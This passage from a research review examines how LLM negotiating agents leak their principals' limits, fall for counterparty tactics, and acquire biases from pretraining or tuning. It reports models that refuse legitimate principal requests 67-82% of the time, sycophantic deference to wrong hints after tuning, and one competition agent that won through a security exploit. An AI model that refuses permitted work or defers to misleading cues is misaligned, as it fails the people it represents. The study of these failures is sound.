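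Even Gemma 4 26B, the most successful model in the benchmark, made this mistake in a dispute with an internet provider. The provider had offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165, but added that its client would file a complaint "if we cannot reach an agreement at or above $145". They settled at $145, the least the client would accept. The agent's sentence reads as a threat, but it also revealed that $145 would be enough to settle.

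These are worst-case costs for a stated limit, because the script always treats the figure as genuine and exploits it fully. A real counterparty might take it for a bluff, and language models often fail to exploit even a limit known to be genuine, as in the grocery sales described earlier. The benchmark doesn't measure what the counterparty could learn from paraphrases or from the agent's offers, so the total cost of leaks could be higher.

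### Keeping secrets under pressure

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* introduces PrincipalBench, a benchmark that covers a wider range of leaks. Each test case lists the facts the principal wants to withhold and other ways of phrasing them. A program searches the agent's messages for these phrasings. Two language models also judge whether the agent leaked a fact, leaked a private limit or refused a legitimate request.

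For example, an agent might be selling a used car listed at $15,000 for an owner who would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know this. The agent fails if it answers "$12,000" when asked for the lowest acceptable price. It also fails if it calls the seller "pretty motivated", which gives no number but invites a low bid, or if it writes "willing to take $12k" in an advertisement the seller asked it to draft.

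Nine of the 13 leading models tested usually resisted the counterparty while still doing what the principal asked. Three refused so much that they often failed their principal, and one fell in between. The table shows how often each problem occurred, first in the 36 main cases and then in 24 cases written later.

| Models | Cases | Leaked a fact | Leaked a private limit | Refused a legitimate request |
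|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Main | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| Selective | New | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Over-refusing | Main | 3% | 0% | 67% |
| Over-refusing | New | 1% | 0% | 82% |

The models that refused too often revealed almost none of their secrets, but a principal could hardly use them to negotiate. Leak rate is therefore a poor way to judge an agent unless we also measure how much the agent gets done.

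The selective models leaked limits less often than most of the models in Liu's benchmark, but this is weak evidence that stronger models leak less. Two of the three prompts in PrincipalBench told the agent to protect private information, and the leak rates are averages over all three. In addition, many of the cases test something other than a price limit.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) measured the effect of an explicit instruction to keep facts private more directly. In each of its 200 tasks, three to seven agents had to agree on a proposal, such as an energy project or a division of funds. In one condition, an agent received public and private facts without labels. In the other, the prompt named the facts to keep private and stated penalties for revealing them. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether it could infer each private fact fully, partly or not at all.

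| Model | Leaked fully or partly, no instruction | Leaked fully or partly, told to keep private | Leaked fully, no instruction | Leaked fully, told to keep private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 12.6% | 8.0% |

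The instruction reduced leaks for every model, but only by 4 to 10 percentage points. Only GPT-5 halved its full disclosures. Most leaks were hints rather than plain statements, so a rule that searches for exact figures would miss them.

These rates may overstate the harm. The judge's question stated the secret, for example by asking whether the judge could infer that a chairman had a financial interest in a project. A counterparty who did not know what to look for might miss the same hint. The tasks also required the agents to reach a proposal that satisfied everyone's private constraints, so revealing something may sometimes have served the principal. The secrets included motives, conflicts of interest and deadlines as well as limits, so the rates don't measure how often these models would name their lowest price.

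### What the offers give away

An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through what it asks for. In the supply-contract negotiations of Liang and Xu, the buyer's limit for any order depended on demand, which only the buyer knew. If the seller offers 60 units that the buyer can resell for 60 each, a buyer with high demand (about 80 units) expects to sell nearly all of them and could pay up to about 3,600. A buyer with low demand expects to sell about 40 and could pay at most about 2,400.

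Low-demand buyers have a reason to reveal their demand, because it justifies a lower payment, while high-demand buyers have a reason to hide theirs. Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each turn and averaged the results for each negotiation. Low-demand buyers signalled their true demand in 64.7% of turns, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns, but low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones in only 1.3%.

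The models' behavior therefore tended in the right direction, but high-demand buyers seldom tried to hide their demand, and their opening quantities usually revealed it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the two types of buyer also make different opening offers in the theoretical benchmark. High-demand buyers departed more clearly from theory by imitating low-demand buyers least often when they were impatient, which is when they should do it most.

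A sequence of prices can reveal a limit more precisely. Suppose a buyer bids 60, then 80, then 90. The second increase is half the first. If that pattern continues, the next increases will be 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which add up to 10, so the bids will approach 100. If the buyer is conceding towards its limit, the limit is 100.

The same calculation works whenever each step is a constant fraction of the one before. For three bids o₁, o₂ and o₃, the value they approach is

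o₃ + (o₃ − o₂)² / [(o₂ − o₁) − (o₃ − o₂)]

With the bids above, this gives 90 + 100/10 = 100. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the bids. A third bid of 93 instead of 90 would have raised the estimate to about 117.

The formula shows where the bids are heading, which may not be the buyer's limit. A buyer with a limit of 130 could make the same three bids while planning to stop at 100. Bargaining advice often recommends making smaller and smaller concessions for this reason, and Bergemann and colleagues included that advice in their models' prompts.

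An agent that splits the difference doesn't reveal its limit this way either. In the earlier example of that rule, a seller opened at 60 and the buyer bid 30, 37.5 and 39.4. The formula gives 40, the price where the two sides meet, but the buyer's limit could be anything above that. An agent's offers reveal the most when it calculates each concession from its own limit, as a careful negotiating program might.

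### Randomising the offers

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes four kinds of leakage from a negotiator's behaviour.

| Kind of leakage | What the counterparty observes | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | How long each response takes | Urgency, or closeness to the limit |
| Trajectory | The shape of the whole concession path | Distance from the limit |
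| Concession | The size and speed of concessions | The gap between the current offer and the limit |
| Convergence | The number of rounds and how the offers settle | How tight the limit is |

The last three overlap because they all come from the same sequence of offers. Encrypting the limit does not prevent any of them. Rani gives the example of a buyer whose budget for health insurance is $3,000 and whose agent bids $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950. Applied to these bids, the formula above gives a limit of about $3,017, even though the agent never mentioned a budget.

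Rani proposes adding a random amount to each bid. The agent calculates its normal bid, then adds a number drawn at random from a bell curve. The curve is wide in the early rounds and narrows towards the end, so the noise is less likely to spoil a nearly agreed deal. If the result exceeds the agent's limit, the agent bids the limit instead.

To test this, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with buyers' limits between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three standard prediction programs to guess the limit from the bids. A guess counted as correct if it was within $300 of the actual limit, which is 5% of the full range. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time.

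The table shows the results as the noise increases. The last column gives the price for a buyer with a $3,000 limit, based on the average ratio of price to limit.

| Maximum noise | Correct guesses | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average price as a share of the limit | Buyer's gain on a $3,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 97.0% | 89.0% | $330 |
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 93.2% | 88.9% | $333 |
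| 0.10 | 56.5% | 91.2% | 90.0% | $300 |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 91.8% | 90.8% | $276 |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 90.5% | 93.2% | $204 |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 90.5% | 95.4% | $138 |

Rani recommends a maximum of 0.25, which halves the accuracy of the guesses. It also makes negotiations about 1.4 times as long and causes more of them to fail. A prediction program that adapted to the noise was right 34.1% of the time, only slightly more often than a similar program that had not adapted (32.5%).

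Rani treats the higher ratio of price to limit as an improvement, but it means the buyer pays closer to its limit. The buyer's average gain falls by about 16% at the recommended setting and by more than half at the highest. This is probably because the counterparty accepts bids that happen to be high and rejects those that happen to be low. Randomising therefore helps the buyer only if the counterparty would otherwise exploit the limit and reduce the buyer's gain by even more. The experiment did not test that, because the prediction programs only observed the bargaining.

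The method also comes with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. It requires that, for any two nearby limits A and B and any set of possible bid sequences,

probability under A ≤ e^ε × probability under B + δ

When ε is small, an observer can learn little from the bids about which limit is the true one. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no sequence of bids is more than about 1.11 times as likely under one limit as under the other.

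The guarantee is far weaker than this at the recommended setting. Each round increases ε by the largest effect a change of limit can have on the bid, divided by the spread of the noise. Rani sets the largest effect to 1 and lets the spread fall to a minimum of 0.05 in the last round. That round alone adds 20 to ε, and e²⁰ is about 485 million. Rani acknowledges that the total can be large and relies instead on the measured fall in correct guesses.

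The proof also assumes that the agent caps its bids at a public ceiling no lower than its limit, whereas in the experiments the agent capped them at the limit itself. Capping at the limit leaks information because several identical bids in a row suggest that the agent has reached its maximum. But with a higher ceiling, the noise could sometimes push a bid above the limit and cause a loss-making deal, so an agent that must never exceed its limit cannot use the version covered by the proof unchanged.

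No language model took part in this test. The simulated buyer's limit was also unusually easy to infer, because its planned bids reached exactly that limit in the final round. It is unknown how much noise would help a language model, whose offers are often round numbers and already partly random. Noise would also protect an agent less against a firm that negotiates with it many times, because the random amounts average out if the agent's limit stays the same.

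### How well models infer a limit

A counterparty gains from these clues only if it can interpret them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested this ability with TERMS-Bench, the benchmark described earlier. At average urgency, its simulated counterparty concedes about 26% of the distance between its last offer and its limit. Without noise, a seller with a limit of 500 that opened at 900 would ask for 796 and then 719, and the formula above would recover the limit exactly.

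The real simulator is harder to read because it adds random noise to its prices and adjusts its concessions based on its stance and, to varying degrees, the agent's concessions. In each round, the tested model had to estimate the simulator's limit, its urgency, and the probability of each of its three possible stances.

The main measure of error averages the errors in limit, urgency and stance. The error in the limit is a fraction of the permitted price range, and the error in urgency uses a scale from 0 to 1. For stance, a model that gave the three possibilities equal probability would score 0.33. The table shows the average error for seven of the 13 models and the share of the surplus they captured when a deal was possible.

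| Model | Average error | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.229 | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 64% |

The best and worst models differed little in error, and the ranking is a poor guide to how well they bargained. GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest negotiator, made better estimates than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stance contributed more to the error than the limit did, so the models probably estimated limits better than these averages suggest.

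The average error in the leading models' estimates stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, although each new offer gave them more evidence. Part of this may be a selection effect, because negotiations with easily understood counterparties may settle early, leaving the harder ones in the later averages. But it also suggests that the models were not calculating the counterparty's limit from its successive concessions.

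Honest clues to the simulator's stance did not help the models either. All 13 captured 1 to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the simulator's messages contained such clues than when the messages were neutral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a warm tone led the models to concede too much.

They then gave some models better information. In one condition, the prompt summarised what a perfect statistical reasoner would believe about the simulator after each offer. In another, it gave the simulator's true limit, urgency and stance. They compared any gains from this information with the gap between the model's normal results and those of a near-optimal program.

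The perfect beliefs closed only 1% of this gap for Claude Opus 4.7, while the true values closed more than 100% of it. The corresponding figures were 18% and about 100% for Grok 4.20, and 18% and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either the perfect beliefs or the true values.

This result seems to conflict with the grocery sales, where Claude Opus 4.7 did worse when it knew the other side's limit. The opponents may explain the difference. In the grocery sales, the other side was a copy of the same model and often opened with an extreme demand, whereas the simulator concedes towards its limit by a fixed rule. The TERMS-Bench prompt also revealed urgency and stance, so the limit alone may account for only part of the gain.

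Instead of relying on a language model to infer the other side's limit from its concessions, a firm could run a standard prediction program, like those in Rani's test, and put the estimate in its own agent's prompt. But the models gained much more from exact values than from the best possible estimates, so an agent that states its limit probably helps its opponent much more than one that reveals it only through its offers.

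## Tactics and losses in tournaments, pilots and simulated markets

A weakness costs a principal money only if counterparties take advantage of it, deliberately or not. Researchers designed many of the experiments described so far to expose a specific weakness, so the results may overstate what an agent loses in ordinary bargaining. Tournaments and trial markets are less controlled, but in most of them each side is trying to get a good deal.

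### One tactic at a time

The best-controlled comparison of tactics still comes from a scripted benchmark. Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 205 situations from SovereignNegotiation-Bench, each against a cooperative counterparty and several hostile ones. The agent's prompt was identical every time, so any difference in results beyond chance is due to the counterparty's tactic.

The main score, faithful success, requires an agent to reach a deal within its instructions, or to walk away when no such deal exists. In either case, it must not exceed the principal's limit, skip a required approval or give away private information. With a cooperative counterparty, the models succeeded 38% of the time on average. The table shows the change in percentage points under each tactic. The last column covers the five models that succeeded more than half the time with a cooperative counterparty (70% on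 average). It uses rounded results for each model.

| Tactic | What the counterparty does | Change, all 17 models | Change, five best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offers | Opens low and concedes slowly | −7 | −10 |
| Stonewalling | Claims that its offer is final | −9 | −20 |
| Requests for private facts | Asks for a sensitive fact or the limit | −3 | −3 |
| False urgency | Claims that its offer will soon expire | 0 | 0 |
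| False authority | Invents a law or policy that caps its offer | +1 | +1 |

The average across all models understates how much hard bargaining can reduce a competent agent's success rate, because four models succeeded in fewer than 10% of their cooperative negotiations and so could not drop much further. Under stonewalling, the success rate of Gemma 4 26B, the most successful model, fell from 82% to 56%, and that of Qwen3.5 27B fell from 59% to 23%.

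These falls don't measure bias alone, because low offers and stonewalling also change what the counterparty will agree to. A counterparty that concedes slowly offers worse terms at every turn, and the agent has only ten turns. Even an agent that ignored the low opening offer would find it harder to reach acceptable terms in time.

Stonewalling mostly exposes a different mistake, the failure to ask for a supervisor. An institutional counterparty using this tactic claims that its offer is final and that nobody can review it, then ignores all evidence until the agent asks for a supervisor anyway. Asking takes one turn and a supervisor is always available, but the models asked in only 56% of these negotiations. In the rest, they apparently accepted the claim as true or did not consider challenging it.

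The other three tactics change only the counterparty's words, and its offers follow the same schedule as in the cooperative version. Of the three, only requests for private facts did measurable harm. In one situation, a hospital's agent asks how much the patient has in savings, as if the question were routine. Depending on the model, agents gave away the requested fact or limit in 2% to 56% of the negotiations that used this tactic.

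False claims about deadlines and laws did not measurably affect faithful success, though this score does not always reflect worse prices. The models failed in 62% of negotiations even when the counterparty was cooperative.

### Five models against each other

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which each of five models from 2025 bargained as buyer and as seller against all five, including a copy of itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The table covers the 400 products where a deal was possible, and the surplus shares count only negotiations that ended in a deal.

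| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

In both roles, OpenAI's o3 won the most from each deal and lost the fewest deals, although a tough negotiator might expect larger gains per deal to come with more lost deals.

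Its selling style looks like strong evidence for extreme opening offers. It opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, while the other sellers opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them, giving up 55% of the gap between its asking price and its limit each round. At those rates, a seller with a $100 limit would open at $304 and drop to about $192 in the next round, roughly where the other sellers started.

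But an opening of three times the limit was less extreme than it sounds. About 60% of the products came from Craigslist, and for these the researchers drew the seller's limit from between 30% and 45% of the advertised price. A seller that asked for the advertised price would therefore open at about 2.7 times its limit on average. If o3's average holds for these products, it asked for slightly more than the advertised price, while the other models asked for much less. Every model could look up that price, so o3's advantage may come partly from making better use of market information.

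Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well without an extreme opening. It started at about twice its limit, like the weaker sellers, but conceded only 43% of the remaining distance per round. It lost a few more deals than GPT-4.1 but still captured more of the surplus as a seller, 67% compared with 55%, counting failed negotiations as zero.

Sellers always named the first price, and they took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. The seller's share was only 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with a copy of itself, compared with 67.7% when o3 did the same. DeepSeek-V3 made the mildest opening offers of the five models, which fits evidence from human negotiations that going first helps mainly when the offer is ambitious.

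A demanding opening also has to leave room for concessions. Liu included a simple program that never conceded, and the scripted counterparty walked away from it in 97% of negotiations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. In each round it closed 67% of the gap between its bid and its limit, compared with 47% for o3. With a limit of $100 and a bid of $60, that would mean raising the bid to $87 instead of $79. Flash also had the lowest deal rate despite conceding quickly, possibly because a buyer that reaches its limit early has nothing left to offer if the seller still wants more. When o3 sold to Flash, it took 88% of the surplus.

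Quick concession is an incomplete explanation, though. The researchers measured concession rates only in negotiations that ended in a valid deal, so the rates do not show how Flash behaved in those it lost. Flash also did about as well as GPT-4.1 when it was the seller.

The clearest losses came from the 200 products for which no price suited both sides. GPT-4.1, selling to o3, agreed to a price below its own limit for 11.5% of these products, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 9.5%. Averaged over all five opponents, sellers agreed to loss-making deals with o3 5% of the time, and with every other buyer at most 0.4% of the time. Copies of o3 never made this mistake against each other. The prompt instructed every model to check each price against its limit before agreeing, so these deals were errors by the sellers, regardless of what o3 did to cause them.

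The tournament cannot show how much of o3's success came from exploiting biases. Each model chose its own opening and concessions, and a stronger model may have done everything better. Some models may also have followed the prompt's bargaining advice better than others.

### Desperation, warmth and dominance

Tone can also affect the price. In 2024 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, an agent that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4.

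In theory, this tactic should backfire, because the other side can offer less to an agent that seems to have no good alternative. GPT-4 offered more instead, perhaps because it responded to the plea as it would to a user in trouble. This behavior is closer to a real bias than most of the tournament results, but the evidence comes from one old model.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied tone on a much larger scale. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, and offered prizes for the best. Every agent then negotiated with every other over the sale of a used chair, a rental agreement and a job offer, which produced more than 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini with the same settings, so the differences between them came from their prompts.

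GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance, and one of the researchers checked some of the ratings. Agents with warmer prompts reached significantly more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, which covered several terms, they also earned more points overall. In completed deals alone, however, they earned fewer points, while agents with more dominant prompts earned more but created less joint value.

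Warm agents earned fewer points per deal, perhaps because they avoided breakdowns and so completed difficult negotiations with little to gain, rather than because they were soft. People also wrote their own prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that helped. A firmer test would add a fixed warm or dominant instruction to randomly chosen prompts.

The overall winner's prompt told the agent to prepare before bargaining by reasoning step by step about its goals, the value of each term, its acceptable price range, the other side's priorities and the best strategy. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. The prompt seems to have given the agent general negotiating skill. Models that already reason before answering would probably gain less from the same instructions.

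A different agent claimed the most value, but it relied on a security exploit, so its success reveals little about bargaining biases.

### Trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend and could close deals without asking the employee.

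Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and people later exchanged the goods from one of the runs. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. That run and one other used Claude Opus 4.5 for every agent. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of that. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person.

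Anthropic also found that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated extra amount a Haiku buyer paid for the same item, so much of it probably arose because the two groups bought different items.

In two sales, Opus, the stronger model, got a higher price than Haiku for the same item. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. Opus also sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The owner's instructions didn't change between runs, so the stronger model's advantage came partly from choosing a better asking price.

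The $65 bike sale also contains two behaviours from the earlier experiments. The buyer's agent advertised that it had a budget of up to $100. The seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, making no obvious use of the stated budget. The budget was hardly a secret anyway, because everyone had been given the same amount.

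The experiment doesn't isolate any bias, and Haiku may have lost money because it lacked negotiating skill. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about model size in *The Automated but Risky Game*, a benchmark of buyer and seller agents in consumer markets. If stronger models generally bargain better, a principal can lose money to a counterparty that has a better model but knows nothing about anchoring.

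### Whether aggressive instructions help

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem friendly to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, and they didn't significantly lower what buyers paid.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more on average in their interviews. The $6 difference was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. That adjustment could hide an anchoring effect. If a seller gets a higher price by asking for more, controlling for the asking price also removes the benefit of the tactic. But people who asked for more may have owned better things.

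This seems to conflict with the higher prices that Takenami and colleagues got by telling sellers to open high. But their prompt explained a specific tactic, whereas an instruction to "negotiate hard" leaves the agent to decide what that means. Project Deal was also much smaller, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In Vaccaro's competition, people had several days to test and revise their prompts, which may be why prompts mattered so much more there.

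Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) studied the same question in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

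Anthropic concluded that this market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted, not because of how they bargained. Participants had ranked ten books, and their agents put pairs of those books in the same order only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that misunderstands its principal's preferences can make a bad trade even if it resists every tactic.

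### Losses that people notice and losses they miss

People can also talk a model into an obviously bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and employees goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. This is one of the few examples of real customers exploiting a model for real goods, but they were having fun with a colleague's experiment. Nobody compared the tactics they used, so Anthropic's account doesn't show which weakness was responsible.

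Smaller losses are harder to notice. In Project Deal, Opus represented 28 people in one of the mixed runs and Haiku represented them in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model they had in each run, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also rated individual deals as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was neutral.

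A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. But it makes sense that a person who sees only the final price would struggle to notice a loss of two or three dollars. Closing a deal is also weak evidence that an agent served its principal well, since 48% of the agreements across all the tactics in Liu's benchmark breached at least one duty to the principal.

### Taking the first proposal

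Most of these experiments match one buyer with one seller, so they cannot show how well an agent compares rival offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents contact several businesses and receive proposals. The models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by making a better offer.

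Accepting the first proposal is a different weakness from anchoring, because an anchored customer still bargains. A customer that takes the first proposal gives up its outside options and may never learn what the other businesses would have offered. Those options can be valuable even in a small market, as when rival buyers pushed the price of the ruby above the seller's asking price.

Taking the first proposal can make sense when delay would hurt the customer or the other offers are likely to be similar. But if several proposals are already waiting, their order of arrival is a poor guide to which is best. A business that knew of the habit could exploit it, without any skill at bargaining, by replying at once with a mediocre offer.

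## Whether the biases come from training text

If many agents picked up the same bias from the same training text, a business that has learned to exploit it in one agent can exploit it in the others. Developers build most language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people, and the result is called a base model. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and to give answers that people like. Whoever deploys the model then writes a prompt that gives it a role and a goal. A bias could come from any of these steps, and the evidence should look different depending on which one it came from.

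| Possible source | Base model | Two bases with the same tuning data | One model with different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text in pretraining | Already biased, in the human direction | Each keeps its own biases | Bias stays |
| Tuning that rewards agreeable answers | Little or no bias | Biases become alike | Bias stays |
| Prompt or role | Depends on the prompt | Alike under the same prompt | Bias changes |

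The sources can also combine. For example, pretraining might leave a tendency that shows only after tuning has taught the model to answer questions.

### Early signs that tuning adds biases

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions. One test offered a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble is worth more on average ($3,200), but people tend to take the sure amount. They are less drawn to the $3,000 when both options are risky. The bias score is the share of choices for the $3,000 option when it is certain, minus the share when it is not. The score was 0.00 for the original GPT-3 and 0.67 for a version tuned with human feedback. With tuning, it rose from 0.03 to 0.29 for Mistral 7B and from 0.09 to 0.17 for Google's T5.

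The tuned models were also more likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable. Results for a third bias, the effect of adding an inferior option to a choice, were mixed. The study did not test anchoring or gain-loss framing.

These results seem to suggest that the biases come from tuning, but a base model can score zero because it is unbiased or because it does not understand the question and answers almost at random. GPT-3's score of zero is therefore weak evidence that pretraining introduced no bias.

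### Swapping the tuning data

A later experiment, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning more directly. The researchers tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two sets of example instructions that developers had used to tune them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each pairing three times, changing only the random seed, which made 12 models. They then scored every model from −1 to 1 on 32 biases, including anchoring and framing, with positive scores indicating a bias in the same direction as in humans. In one anchoring test, a manager chooses how much testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, and the biased version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

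Models built on the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. If each model's 32 scores are treated as a point in space, models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. For models with the same and different tuning data, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.24 and 1.28. Even the groups with a shared base overlapped heavily. On a standard measure of separation, where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means tight and distant ones, they scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for the groups with shared tuning data.

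The appendix gives anchoring and framing separately. The table shows the average for each combination, with the three runs in brackets.

| Base model | Tuning data | Anchoring | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.04 (0.14, −0.03, 0.02) | 0.52 (0.66, 0.32, 0.60) |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.08 (0.13, 0.09, 0.02) | 0.47 (0.58, 0.46, 0.36) |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.18 (0.28, 0.29, −0.01) | 0.13 (0.14, 0.22, 0.04) |
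| T5-11B | Flan | 0.15 (0.16, 0.10, 0.19) | 0.11 (−0.06, 0.09, 0.29) |

The framing results fit the pretraining explanation well, since every OLMo run scored higher than every T5 run. The anchoring results are much less clear, because scores differed by up to 0.30 between runs with the same base model and the same data.

The tuning in this experiment was also fairly light. To save computing power, the researchers trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model, and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Google's own fully tuned Flan-T5 scored 0.44 for framing and 0.33 for anchoring, compared with 0.11 and 0.15 for the experiment's lightly tuned T5. The published, fully tuned OLMo scored 0.35 for framing, so the large framing gap between the two bases disappears with full tuning. Some of this could be chance, as there is only one published version of each model, but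 it suggests that heavier tuning can change framing about as much as a different base does. However, six fully tuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral also clustered by base.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, so even a clear effect of the base model would not show that models learn their biases from human text. If both had simply absorbed human framing effects, their scores should have been closer.

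### Cues that base models ignore

The strongest evidence for tuning as a source of the biases comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was a remark such as "I think the answer is C", an irrelevant fact or a set of wrongly labelled examples. They counted how often models that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer with it.

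| Model family | Switches, base model | Switches, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts rather than rates, and a model that answers fewer questions correctly at first has fewer chances to switch. For OLMo 2, the researchers also calculated rates at successive stages of training. The base model switched on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example transcripts, it switched on 57.7%. This was the largest change between any two stages, and it came before the stages that reward preferred answers. At least in this model, learning to imitate helpful replies was enough to make it defer to hints.

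Qwen is a large exception. Gupta and colleagues note that its developers used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. The base model may therefore have learned a tuned model's habits from text, though the comparison cannot test this. If so, pretraining already passes on some of the effects of tuning, and it will pass on more as models write more of the pretraining text.

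A simple classifier could partly predict from a base model's internal activity which suggested answers the tuned version would later follow. Given one question where the tuned model followed the suggestion and one where it did not, the classifier ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 54% when the suggestion was removed from the prompt. For the other kinds of cue, removing the suggestion made almost no difference to the classifier's accuracy. This fits an account in which pretraining teaches a model to register what someone has suggested and tuning teaches it to go along.

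### Anchoring before tuning

A suggested answer is not quite an anchor, because the person suggesting it may know something. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used numbers that carry no information. They preceded each of 100 factual questions with a sentence about a slot machine showing a number, and compared the answers with those given when a row of Xs replaced the number. Models chose from nine values ranging from the low anchor to the high one. The table shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of that range.

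| Model | After a low number | After a high number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% |

One question had anchors of 15 and 49 days, a range of 34 days. A shift of 13.4% of that range is about 4.6 days, and a shift of 20.2% is about 6.9 days.

Both model families therefore showed anchoring before tuning. Tuning strengthened it in Qwen, but in Llama tuning strengthened the effect of low numbers and weakened the effect of high ones. Qwen's base model is poor evidence about human text, for the reason above, so Llama's small shift is better evidence that pretraining alone can produce anchoring.

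The same Llama base model almost never followed the misleading hints, so the two weaknesses seem to have partly different sources. An opening offer is both a number and a proposal from another party, so a tendency from pretraining could pull a model towards the number while a tendency from tuning makes it give in to the proposal.

### Biases that do not match people's

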